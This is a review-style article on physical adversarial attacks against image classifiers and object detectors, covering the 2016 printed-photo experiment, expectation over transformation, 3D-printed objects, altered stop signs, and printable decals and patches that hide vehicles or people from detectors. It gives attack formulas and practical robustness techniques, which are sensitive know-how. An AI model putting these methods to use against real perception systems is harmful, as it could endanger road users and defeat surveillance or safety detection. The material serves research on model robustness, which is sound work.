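# Physical-world adversarial attacks on perception systems and learned agents

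## Adversarial examples and the printed-photo experiment of 2016

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording or a piece of text, and the alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. In a survey of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known cases to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown that adversarial examples work against simple spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the phenomenon when they found it in deep neural networks, the many-layered models used in modern image recognition.

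In those early studies, the attacker edited an image file and fed it directly to the model. A robot or a driverless car takes its input from a camera, so an attacker has to change something in front of the lens. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, were the first to test whether such slight alterations still work when seen through a camera. They printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled the model.

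### Classifiers, losses and perturbations

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It receives an image as numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and outputs a probability for each class. Inception v3, the classifier in the 2016 experiment, was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually score classifiers by top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose most probable class is the true one. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the true class is among the five most probable.

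Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on a given image. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each number it depends on went up slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's internal parameters to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the image to raise the loss. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, liken this to undoing the training.

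The change made to the image is the perturbation. Some limit has to apply to it, since an attacker free to repaint the whole picture could simply swap in a different one. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation r, measured by ordinary Euclidean length, that would make a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still in its valid range

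They solved this approximately with a numerical optimiser and succeeded on every image they tried. Random noise is far less effective. When noise made handwritten digits barely readable, about half were still classified correctly, while adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

Kurakin and his co-authors set a different limit, a maximum change to each pixel value, written ε (epsilon) and measured in brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. At ε = 16, a value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116. People see a change of that size as slight noise, if they notice it at all.

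### What the attacker knows and can reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attack is made without that knowledge. NIST also uses the term gray-box for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a model performs against the strongest possible attacker. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could attempt, and they are feasible partly because an adversarial example built on one model tends to fool others, a property called transfer.

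The attacker's access to the input matters as much as knowledge of the model. A digital attack edits the data after the sensor has recorded it, while a physical attack changes the scene or the sensor so that the sensor itself produces the altered data. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) points out that the access digital attacks assume is hard to get in the real world, but that physical attacks still build on digital methods. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic signs, divides a physical attack into four stages: computing the perturbation, manufacturing the object that carries it, capturing that object with a sensor, and attacking the model. Ink, lighting and optics can each spoil the pattern before it reaches the model. The resulting loss of success is called the digital-to-physical gap, and it is why physical attacks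 typically need much larger perturbations.

Adversarial examples can also target reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera frame, and picks an action, such as steering left. The environment then returns a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. The agent's policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over time. For such an agent, an adversarial example is an observation altered so that the policy picks a bad action. Unlike a classifier's mistake on one picture, a bad action changes what the agent observes next, so a single error can lead it into situations it never met in training, though it may also recover a moment later.

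### Three ways to compute the perturbation

The 2016 experiment used three white-box attacks. The simplest, which the paper calls the fast method, came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and most of the literature knows it as the fast gradient sign method:

X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y_true))

Here X is the clean image, y_true its true class, J the loss and ∇J the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size. At ε = 16, a pixel value of 120 becomes 136 if raising it would raise the loss, and 104 if lowering it would. Every value with a non-zero gradient changes by the full ε, and the computation takes a single backward pass through the network.

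Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If every value shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift increases the sum, which grows by ε·m·n in total, where n is the number of input values and m the average size of a weight. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values. With weights of size 0.01, moving each value by one level in this way shifts the sum by 2,700, whereas random changes of one level up or down mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 5. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, although not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. In their best-known example, a change about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image caused an ImageNet classifier to label a panda as a gibbon.

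The fast method has held up better than the linear theory behind it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tracked how a network's response changes along the line from a clean image to the adversarial image the fast method makes from it. The two images lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, although they would lie on the same piece if the theory were right. The attack direction also crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction did.

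Kurakin and his co-authors introduced the other two attacks. The basic iterative method repeats the fast step with a small step size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

X₀ = X, then Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ + α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y_true)))

The Clip operation keeps each value within ε of the original and within the range 0 to 255. With α = 1, each step changes a value by at most one level, and at ε = 16 the attack takes 20 steps. Unlike the fast method, which takes only one step, it can change direction between steps.

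Both of these attacks push the model away from the right answer without choosing a wrong one. ImageNet contains many near-identical classes, and an attack that makes the model confuse two breeds of sled dog has achieved little. The iterative least-likely-class method therefore picks as its target the class that the model considers least probable for the clean image, written y_LL, and lowers the loss for that class:

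X₀ = X, then Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y_LL)))

The minus sign makes the difference: the image moves towards the target class, and a dog may end up as an airplane.

On image files, attacks that used more computation were stronger. Across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the fast method roughly halved Inception v3's top-1 accuracy even at the smallest ε, then improved little up to ε = 32. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a companion paper, reported that the model's error rate was 63% to 69% under the fast method and more than 99% under the least-likely-class method.

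### From the office printer to the phone camera

For the physical test, Kurakin and colleagues laid out pairs of clean and adversarial images on sheets of paper, with a QR code in each corner, and printed them at 600 dots per inch. They then photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone. Software found the four QR codes, straightened the page, cut out each picture and scaled it back to its original size. If it could not find all four codes, it discarded the photo. This typically removed 3% to 6% of the images and never more than 10%. The team then ran Inception v3 on the cropped photos and on the original files.

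They deliberately controlled lighting, angle and distance only loosely, so that small variations might break the attack. None of the three attacks accounted for the printer or the camera.

The team tested each combination of attack and ε in two ways. In the first, they drew 102 images at random. In the second, the prefiltered case, they chose 102 images that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, by both the top-1 and top-5 standards, with a confidence threshold of 0.8 on the model's top prediction. The prefiltered case represents an attacker who tries many pictures on a copy of the model and prints only the ones that work.

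At ε = 16 in the random case, the model recognised 79.8% of the clean images from their photos but only 36.4% of the fast-method images. Most of the attack's effect survived printing and photographing. The least-likely-class method lost much more of its effect. It had reduced the model's accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files, but accuracy on the photos was 60.0%, compared with 71.1% for the clean images photographed alongside them.

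### Destruction rate

Accuracy alone does not show how many working attacks the camera undid, because it mixes them with images that the attack never managed to spoil and images that the model gets wrong anyway. Kurakin and colleagues therefore defined the destruction rate, the share of working adversarial images that stop working after a transformation such as printing and photographing:

d = (images classified correctly when clean, wrongly when adversarial, and correctly again after the transformation) ÷ (images classified correctly when clean and wrongly when adversarial)

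Suppose an attacker starts with 100 images. The model classifies 85 of them correctly before the attack, and the attack makes it misclassify 48 of those 85. The destruction rate is calculated from these 48 images only. If the model classifies 6 of them correctly after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 6/48, or 12.5%, and the model still misclassifies the other 42. These are round numbers close to those of the fast method at ε = 16.

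The table below gives Kurakin and colleagues' top-1 results for the largest and smallest ε in the photo test. The accuracy columns are for adversarial images in the random case.

| Attack | ε | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photos | Destruction rate, random | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Fast | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
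| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

In the first row, one in eight attacks that worked on the image files failed after the images were printed and photographed, yet the model was no more accurate on the photos than on the files. This is because photography also causes mistakes. Clean images in the same test lost about five points of accuracy between file and photo, and attacked images that the model had classified correctly as files could be misclassified once photographed for the same reason.

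This exposes a weakness in the measure, which does not account for whether the model can still recognise a photo of the clean picture. In the prefiltered test of the fast method at ε = 16, the model classified every clean file correctly but only 81.8% of the clean photos. Some errors counted as surviving attacks would probably have happened without an attack. The samples are also small, with a separate set of 102 images for each condition. The model's accuracy on the clean files ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% depending on the draw, so a gap of a few points between two rows means little, but the gap between 12.5% and 72.2% is far too wide to be due to chance.

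### Why the stronger attacks survived less well

Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to the iterative methods' subtler changes. The fast method changes nearly every pixel by the full ε and leaves a coarse, heavy pattern. The iterative methods find finer patterns, which can change many pixel values by less than ε but depend on exact relations between neighbouring pixels. Printing and photographing disturb these relations first. This explanation fits the finding that a smaller ε led to a higher destruction rate for almost every attack.

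The team applied simpler changes one at a time to 1,000 image files at ε = 16 to see which part of the process destroyed the adversarial examples. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. No transformation destroyed every adversarial example.

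Later measurements of printed patterns help explain that split. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) studied patches, which are confined, visible patterns that an attacker prints and places in a scene. It found that cameras miss their finest detail and that a printed patch is darker than its file by about 30 levels on average, nearly twice the largest perturbation in the 2016 photo test. But darkening shifts neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, so most of the contrast between them remains. The attack depends on that contrast, which blur removes by averaging neighbouring pixels.

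Prefiltering helped the fast method, as expected, but surprisingly hurt the iterative ones. At ε = 16, the destruction rate of the basic iterative method rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. The model also classified more of the photographed adversarial images correctly when they were prefiltered than when they were chosen at random. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach very high confidence through especially subtle adjustments, so filtering for confident errors selects the perturbations least likely to survive printing and photographing. The choice of pictures may also have contributed, because the model is more likely to return to the right answer on easily recognised pictures once the perturbation fades. In the tests of the basic iterative method at ε = 16, it recognised 93.3% of the clean photos in the prefiltered case, against 72.9% in the random case.

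### Tests with compression, scanners and ballots

Other groups took up the question within months, and their results diverged. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, varied the size of fast-method perturbations and compressed the resulting images as JPEGs. At ε = 1 the attack cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 58% to 23%, and compression brought it back to 48%. At ε = 10 compression raised it only from 9% to 17%. When they instead scrambled the changes that compression makes and added them back as noise of the same strength, accuracy at ε = 1 fell to 7%, so compression was doing more to weak perturbations than adding noise. A decade later, the pattern looks similar for detectors of AI-made images. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*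 (2026), mild compression or blur weakened attacks only slightly, and heavier compression or blur harmed the detectors themselves.

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) were much more sceptical, concluding in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* that adversarial examples in text recognition are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". They had handwritten digits on bank cheques in mind, and simulated a scanner by shifting each image by one pixel, adding noise, blurring, cropping and resizing. Together these steps restored the right answer for about 80% of 10,000 fast-method examples. Converting the images to pure black and white, a routine step in text recognition, restored 99%.

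The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Graese and colleagues raised ε for each digit only until the model first made a mistake, so almost any disturbance could restore the correct classification. An attacker who could use a larger ε would do so. The effect of the black-and-white step also depends on the image, because it removes nothing from a digit but most of the content of a colour photograph.

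In the largest recent test of this kind, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial images of ballot bubbles, the ovals that voters fill in. They tested four models of their own that judge whether a bubble is filled, none of which is part of the US election system. A panel of six election-security experts helped choose perturbations too faint to notice. One attack, a modern relative of the basic iterative method, could change each pixel by at most 16 levels, the same limit as in the 2016 experiment. It reduced two of the models to 0% accuracy on image files, but both returned to 100% after the images were printed, scanned and cleaned of print noise.

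On printed images, the most effective attack for three of the four models was one that limits the total change across all pixels but lets single pixels change a lot. Under this attack, the largest model had 50% accuracy on both image files and prints. Another model still had 97% accuracy, about the same as with no attack. Kamal and colleagues then used three standard measures of similarity to check whether the perturbations that the printer reproduced most faithfully were also the most successful, and found no strong link. Whether a perturbation survives printing therefore depends on the model and the printer as well as on how subtle it is, and attack rankings from image files are a poor guide to which attacks will work in print.

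### The four predictions

Several conditions of the 2016 test made the attack easier than it would be outside an office. The phone pointed almost straight at the page in ordinary indoor light. The software used QR codes to locate each picture exactly, and a street scene would not have them. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) soon applied the same metric, destruction rate, to photos taken from different distances and reported that distance severely disrupted most attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also had full access to the model in the 2016 test. For the black-box case, they offered only a demonstration, with no success rate. They pointed a phone running an image-recognition app with a different model at several printed images, and the label changed from the right one to a wrong one.

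Kurakin and colleagues had not adapted the perturbations to printing, so they regarded their figures as a lower bound on what a purpose-built attack could achieve. At about the same time, Sharif and colleagues tailored an attack to the camera, with printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition.

The paper predicted four further kinds of attack. The first would use physical objects other than images printed on paper. These objects have depth, so a moving camera captures different sides of them, and they share the picture with their surroundings. The second would target other kinds of machine-learning systems, such as sophisticated reinforcement learning agents, where success is measured by the agent's behavior over time rather than by a single wrong label.

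The third would work without access to the model's parameters and architecture, presumably by transfer. In the companion paper, iterative attacks, the strongest on a known model, transferred to other models less well than one-step attacks, which was a reason for caution. The fourth would raise the success rate by modelling the physical transformation while building the adversarial example. This approach became expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises an attack to work on average over a chosen range of viewpoints, lighting and other changes.

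Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio also hoped that others would find effective defences. Their own first attempt, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, was adversarial training, which mixes correctly labelled adversarial examples into the training data. It raised Inception v3's accuracy against one-step attacks at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to its accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained model's accuracy was only 1.5% against the iterative least-likely-class method at the same ε. Nearly nine years later, NIST still described a history of defences that pass tests against weak attacks and then fail against stronger ones.

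## Building attacks that survive viewpoint, lighting and printing

In the 2016 experiment, the camera was almost square to the page, but the view from a moving car keeps changing. As the car approaches a road sign, the sign grows in the image, its outline tilts and the light on it changes, so a perturbation that works in one frame may fail in the next. In 2017, one group of researchers therefore concluded that adversarial examples posed little threat to self-driving cars. Another group designed its attack to account for the changing view, using a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), which has been a standard part of patch attacks ever since.

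### The dispute over moving cameras

In July 2017, Jiajun Lu and three colleagues at the University of Illinois made the sceptical case in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They tested YOLO, an object detector, which returns a box, a class and a confidence for each object it finds in an image. They altered 100 photos of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were so small, this was like seeing a real sign from a few metres away. They allowed strong perturbations, with ε = 51 for the fast method, more than three times the largest value in the 2016 photo test.

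At 0.5 metres the detector found 29% of the signs altered with the basic iterative method, against 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, but missing most clean signs at that distance left few detections for the attack to prevent. The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector misread an altered sign in only one run, when it labelled the sign a sports ball for two frames. The team argued that a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would ignore such brief errors.

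The exception was a set of perturbations made with the fast method against a traffic-sign classifier, which were coarser and worked better from further away. Detection of these signs, relative to clean ones, fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres. Coarse patterns can therefore survive at distances that wipe out fine ones. The paper closed by asking whether anyone could construct examples that are adversarial "for many or most viewing conditions".

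OpenAI responded within about a week with *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), which confirmed that standard adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging one by a factor of 1.002, or 0.6 pixels on a picture 300 pixels wide, was enough to undo it. But when OpenAI optimised the perturbation over many randomly rescaled copies of the picture, a single altered image fooled the classifier at every scale in the chosen range. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the optimisation made the attack withstand those changes too. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed this into a general method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) and applied it to solid objects.

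### Optimising over a set of views

An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of the target class for one image. EOT raises it on average over a distribution T of transformations that the attacker chooses. With x for the original, x′ for the altered version and y for the target class, the objective is:

maximise over x′: E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ], with t drawn at random from T

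E is the average over random draws of the transformation t, which might rotate, shrink and darken the picture and add noise, all at once. The second term penalises visible change, and λ sets its weight. LAB is a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. The original and altered pictures go through the same transformation before they are compared, so the penalty applies to the picture that reaches the classifier.

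Nobody can average over every possible view, so the attacker estimates the gradient by sampling. At each step, the program draws a batch of n transformations, computes the gradient through each one and takes the mean:

gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇[ log P(y | tᵢ(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(tᵢ(x′)) − LAB(tᵢ(x))‖₂ ]

Each step draws new random transformations, so the sampling errors largely cancel over many steps. The method works only if each transformation is differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how a small change in x′ alters the transformed picture. Flat images meet this condition easily, because rotating, rescaling or brightening one makes each new pixel a weighted sum of old pixels plus a constant.

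A solid object needs one more idea. The attacker controls its texture, the colour pattern wrapped around its surface, while the classifier receives a picture of the object in some pose. Athalye and colleagues observed that once the pose, the camera and the lighting are fixed, simple rendering has the same form as the flat case:

picture = Mx + b

Here x is the texture, M records how much each texture pixel contributes to each picture pixel, and b is the background. The gradient for the texture is the gradient for the picture multiplied by the transpose of M. For a texture pixel on the visible side of the object, this adds up the contributions from every place where it appears in the picture. For one on the far side, the gradient is zero. Researchers call this differentiable rendering. The team modified an ordinary 3D renderer to output the coordinates that make up M, which changes with every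 pose. New poses took a lot of computation, so each batch of 40 could reuse up to 32 from the step before. The formula gives gradients only for colours, since changing the shape would change M.

### Why more views need larger perturbations

A three-pixel example shows that an attack covering several views can require larger pixel changes. Suppose a linear model's score is the weighted sum of the pixels, with weights (3, −1, −2), and the attacker's class wins once this score rises by 0.1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. A second view reverses the order of the pixels, so the weights on the original pixels become (−2, −1, 3). The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε.

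| Change to the pixels | Gain in view one | Gain in view two | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε(1, −1, −1), best for view one alone | 6ε | −4ε | ε |
| ε(1, −1, 1), the EOT choice | 2ε | 2ε | 2ε |

The best change for view one follows the signs of its weights and raises the score by 3ε + ε + 2ε = 6ε. In view two, the same change lowers the score by 4ε, which makes the model more certain of the right answer. EOT instead averages the two sets of weights to get (0.5, −1, 0.5) and follows the signs of that average. The third pixel therefore goes up rather than down, which lowers the score in view one but raises it by more in view two.

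Flipping the decision in view one alone takes ε = 0.1/6 ≈ 0.017, or about four brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Flipping it in both views takes ε = 0.1/2 = 0.05, or about 13 levels. The perturbation has to be three times as strong because changing the first or third pixel in a way that helps the attack in one view hurts it in the other.

If the views disagree enough, no perturbation works. Suppose the set contains all three circular shifts of the pixels. Each pixel then takes each weight once, so its average weight is (3 − 1 − 2)/3 = 0, and no perturbation can raise the average score. Real images have far more pixels and image classifiers are not linear, which gives an attacker more options, but Athalye and colleagues found the same trade-off. An adversarial image that only has to survive rotations of up to 30° needs a smaller perturbation than one that must also survive shifts and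 rescaling. They also noted that a set can be too large for any attack to succeed.

### Results on pictures, simulated objects and 3D prints

The tests used Inception v3, the classifier from the 2016 experiment, and randomly chosen target classes. For flat pictures, the team altered 1,000 ImageNet images and tried each under 1,000 random transformations: scaling by 0.9 to 1.4, rotation of up to 22.5° either way, shifts, slight changes in brightness, and noise. They then made textures for ten digital 3D models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target classes per model. They rendered each of these 200 textured objects in 100 random poses.

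Finally, they had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photos of each. They wanted the classifier to label the turtle as a rifle and the baseball as an espresso.

| Test | Labelled as the target | Labelled as another wrong class | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated objects | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photos | 82% | 16% | 2% |
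| Printed baseball, 100 photos | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The first two rows are averages over images or objects. Success rates on the simulated objects had a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, because a minority of textures did much worse than the rest. EOT maximises an average, so the resulting attack can still work poorly from some views or on some objects.

The printed objects needed a wider set of transformations than the simulated ones. The team added camera noise, lighting that could halve or double the brightness, and errors of up to 30% in the strength of each colour channel. The printer's colours were visibly inaccurate and varied from one print to the next, so a fixed correction would not have worked. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it did not label the altered turtle a rifle, it often gave a related label, such as revolver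 or holster.

labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the team's announcement, described the objects as fooling networks "no matter how the objects are looked at". That is nearly true of the turtle but overstates the result for the baseball. The photographers also chose their viewpoints by walking around the objects, so the percentages describe those photos and not a random sample of views.

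These results answered the Illinois group's question by showing that adversarial examples can work across many views, but they did not show that such examples would work against an approaching car. The flat images varied in scale by a factor of about 1.6, and the camera's distance from the 3D objects varied by a factor of only 1.2. When a car closes from 40 metres to 5 metres, a sign grows eightfold in its camera's image. The target was also a classifier, whereas a car has to locate a sign before classifying it.

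### From classifiers to detectors

Evtimov and colleagues made stop signs that road-sign classifiers misread from various distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on photos and videos of these signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

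Lu and colleagues traced the difference to cropping. Evtimov and colleagues had cut each sign out of its photo and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. Cropping tightly and resizing to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the attack had not been tested against their full effect. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern appears shifted and at varying scales. Lu and colleagues concluded that there was not yet any evidence that a pattern on a physical object could fool a detector.

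Two months later, members of the same group produced such a pattern in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They filmed stop signs from an approaching camera and optimised one pattern over many frames to lower the average score that Faster R-CNN gave to "stop sign". Fooling the detector across the videos took changes that anyone would notice, although a tiny perturbation was enough for a single photo. In edited frames, including those used for the optimisation, the detector found three such signs only 12 times out of 260.

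Printed versions did much worse. Only the most extreme pattern clearly worked. The detector found the sign carrying it in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for a smaller, unaltered sign nearby. Even that pattern failed at close range against the sky, where the detector found the sign in 48 of 51 frames. Lu and colleagues suspect that tiny perturbations work through many small numerical effects that add up, whereas large ones act as patterns that the network recognises. Halving the resolution of the images and then restoring it undid all ten of their single-photo attacks but hardly affected the patterns optimised over many views.

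*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN. This detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then classifies each one, so one correctly classified box can be enough to detect the sign. The attack averaged the loss over all proposed boxes as well as over random backgrounds, sizes and rotations. Gradients could not pass through the step that selects the boxes, so each iteration ran that step first and then held the boxes fixed.

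They photographed printed signs indoors from 5 to 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60°. Their best sign made "person" the detector's top prediction in 87% of these positions. Allowing larger visible changes made the signs more robust but also made the pattern conspicuous. They left the white letters intact so that people could still read the sign. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) likewise reports that modelling the physical variations used in an attack on classifiers was not enough for an attack on detectors.

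### Printable colours and smooth patterns

EOT can treat printing as one more random transformation. Many attacks also add terms to the loss that push the pattern towards colours a printer can produce and shapes a camera can resolve. Sharif and colleagues were the first to use two of these terms in an adversarial attack, when they designed their eyeglass frames.

The non-printability score (NPS) compares every pixel of the pattern with a list of printable colours and grows as the pixel moves away from them. Total variation (TV) measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ:

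TV = Σ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

In a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, with values 0 and 1, almost every pixel adds √2 to the sum. If one half of the pattern is black and the other white, only the pixels along the dividing line add anything. Minimising TV therefore favours large, even areas, which survive blur and distance better. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used a typical combination:

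loss = highest objectness score + 0.01 · NPS + 2.5 · TV

The objectness score is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. Lowering it makes the detector miss the object rather than mislabel it.

There is little direct evidence that these terms help. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) compared patches that hide people from a detector by measuring average precision, which combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A lower value means a stronger attack. An existing patch design reduced average precision from 100 to 25.0 with the NPS term, but only to 44.6 without it. These tests used image files, so printing cannot explain the gap, and because they compared only one patch with one other, the difference could be due to chance. Across a larger set of patches,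 also tested on image files, the TV term made almost no difference.

### Decals built for a measured printer

Lists of printable colours are usually generic, but Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the colours that printing actually produced. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the prints were on average 46% less saturated than the colours requested. They then optimised two-metre by two-metre decals to hide a vehicle from an overhead camera. They made two versions with identical settings, except that one used an evenly spaced set of digital colours and the other used only colours from the measured chart.

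The optimisation included the rest of the physical process as well. Random draws varied the reflectance of the material, its gloss and the lighting. A blur filter removed detail too fine for the camera, which the team calculated from the number of decal pixels that fall within one camera pixel:

ρ = R · g / s

R is the decal's resolution, s its width and g the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. With R = 256, s = 2 metres and g = 0.056 metres, ρ is about 7. The decal is only about 36 camera pixels wide, so most of the fine structure in an unconstrained design would never reach the model.

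The team tested the decals on rendered city scenes, against detectors and segmentation models (which assign a class to every pixel). They counted successes only on vehicles that the model had located when the decal was absent. As a control, they applied an ordinary decal of the same size. The table gives results for six of the eleven models, averaged over three runs per colour set.

| Model | Type | Success, digital colours | Success, measured colours | Ordinary decal |
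|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIPSeg, prompted with "a car" | Segmentation from a text prompt | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| RetinaNet | Detector | 5.4% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| FCOS | Detector | 6.6% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Restricting the attack to real inks unexpectedly strengthened it on three of the six segmentation models with a fixed list of classes, but weakened it on CLIPSeg and on two of the four detectors. Further tests ruled out the explanations that the measured palette helped because it was duller or smaller. Three random palettes with the same number of colours, lightness and saturation, but different hues, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% on SegFormer-B0. The choice of hues evidently matters, but nobody yet knows why.

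The control column shows that most of the apparent success against detectors comes from putting any object of that size on the roof. DeepLabv3's high figures also warrant caution, because that model located only 27% of the vehicles to begin with.

The team also measured how much weaker a decal becomes when it has to work on every vehicle and from every view. They fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 frames, with no limits on colour, and scored it on that same frame. These patterns made the model lose 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single unrestricted pattern for all vehicles made it lose 6.5%, and the printable version 3%. As in the three-pixel example, the shared patterns did worse because different views require different changes, and one pattern has to be a compromise between them.

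For a physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the decal and one without, at distances scaled to match flight altitudes. In the 21 pairs whose equivalent altitude lay within the simulated range, the detector found the vehicle in both photographs.

With zero successes in 21 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% at 95% confidence, which is the solution to (1 − p)²¹ = 0.05. The simulation had predicted 12.1% for views from almost straight above. At that rate, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7% of the time, so the result could be due to either a failed transfer or bad luck. The photos came from only seven camera poses, so they are less informative than 21 independent trials. The team estimates that a conclusive test would need on the order of 100 pairs. Showing how such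 a decal performs in flight would also require an outdoor test with a full-size vehicle.

### Patches that survive a change of scale

When a patch moves away from the camera, each camera pixel averages a larger area of it, and neighbouring colours blend. A total variation penalty discourages fine detail but still permits smooth colour gradients. Bagley and colleagues went further by building the patch from superpixels, small irregular regions of a single colour with sharp borders.

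A clustering algorithm groups pixels that are close in both position and colour, then gives each group its average colour. The attack runs this step inside the optimisation loop and passes gradients back through it. While the grouping is fixed, every pixel receives the average gradient of its group. In a group of four pixels with gradients 4, −2, 1 and 1, each pixel receives 1. The loss can therefore change a whole region's colour but cannot create detail within it. The region's borders shift when the algorithm regroups the pixels at the next step.

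On image files, their two best patches reduced average precision to 22.2 and 16.3, compared with 25.0 for the earlier design. Applying the clustering to a finished patch instead weakened the attack, leaving average precision at 30.6. The optimisation has to include the constraint from the start, because rounding a finished pattern destroys relations between pixels that the attack depends on.

To compare patches under equal conditions, the team displayed them on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, at distances of 2 to 9 metres and from a range of angles. Using a screen meant that the test did not include the effects of printing. The superpixel patches beat the earlier design at most distances and angles, but results varied erratically between positions, and every patch tended to become less effective with distance.

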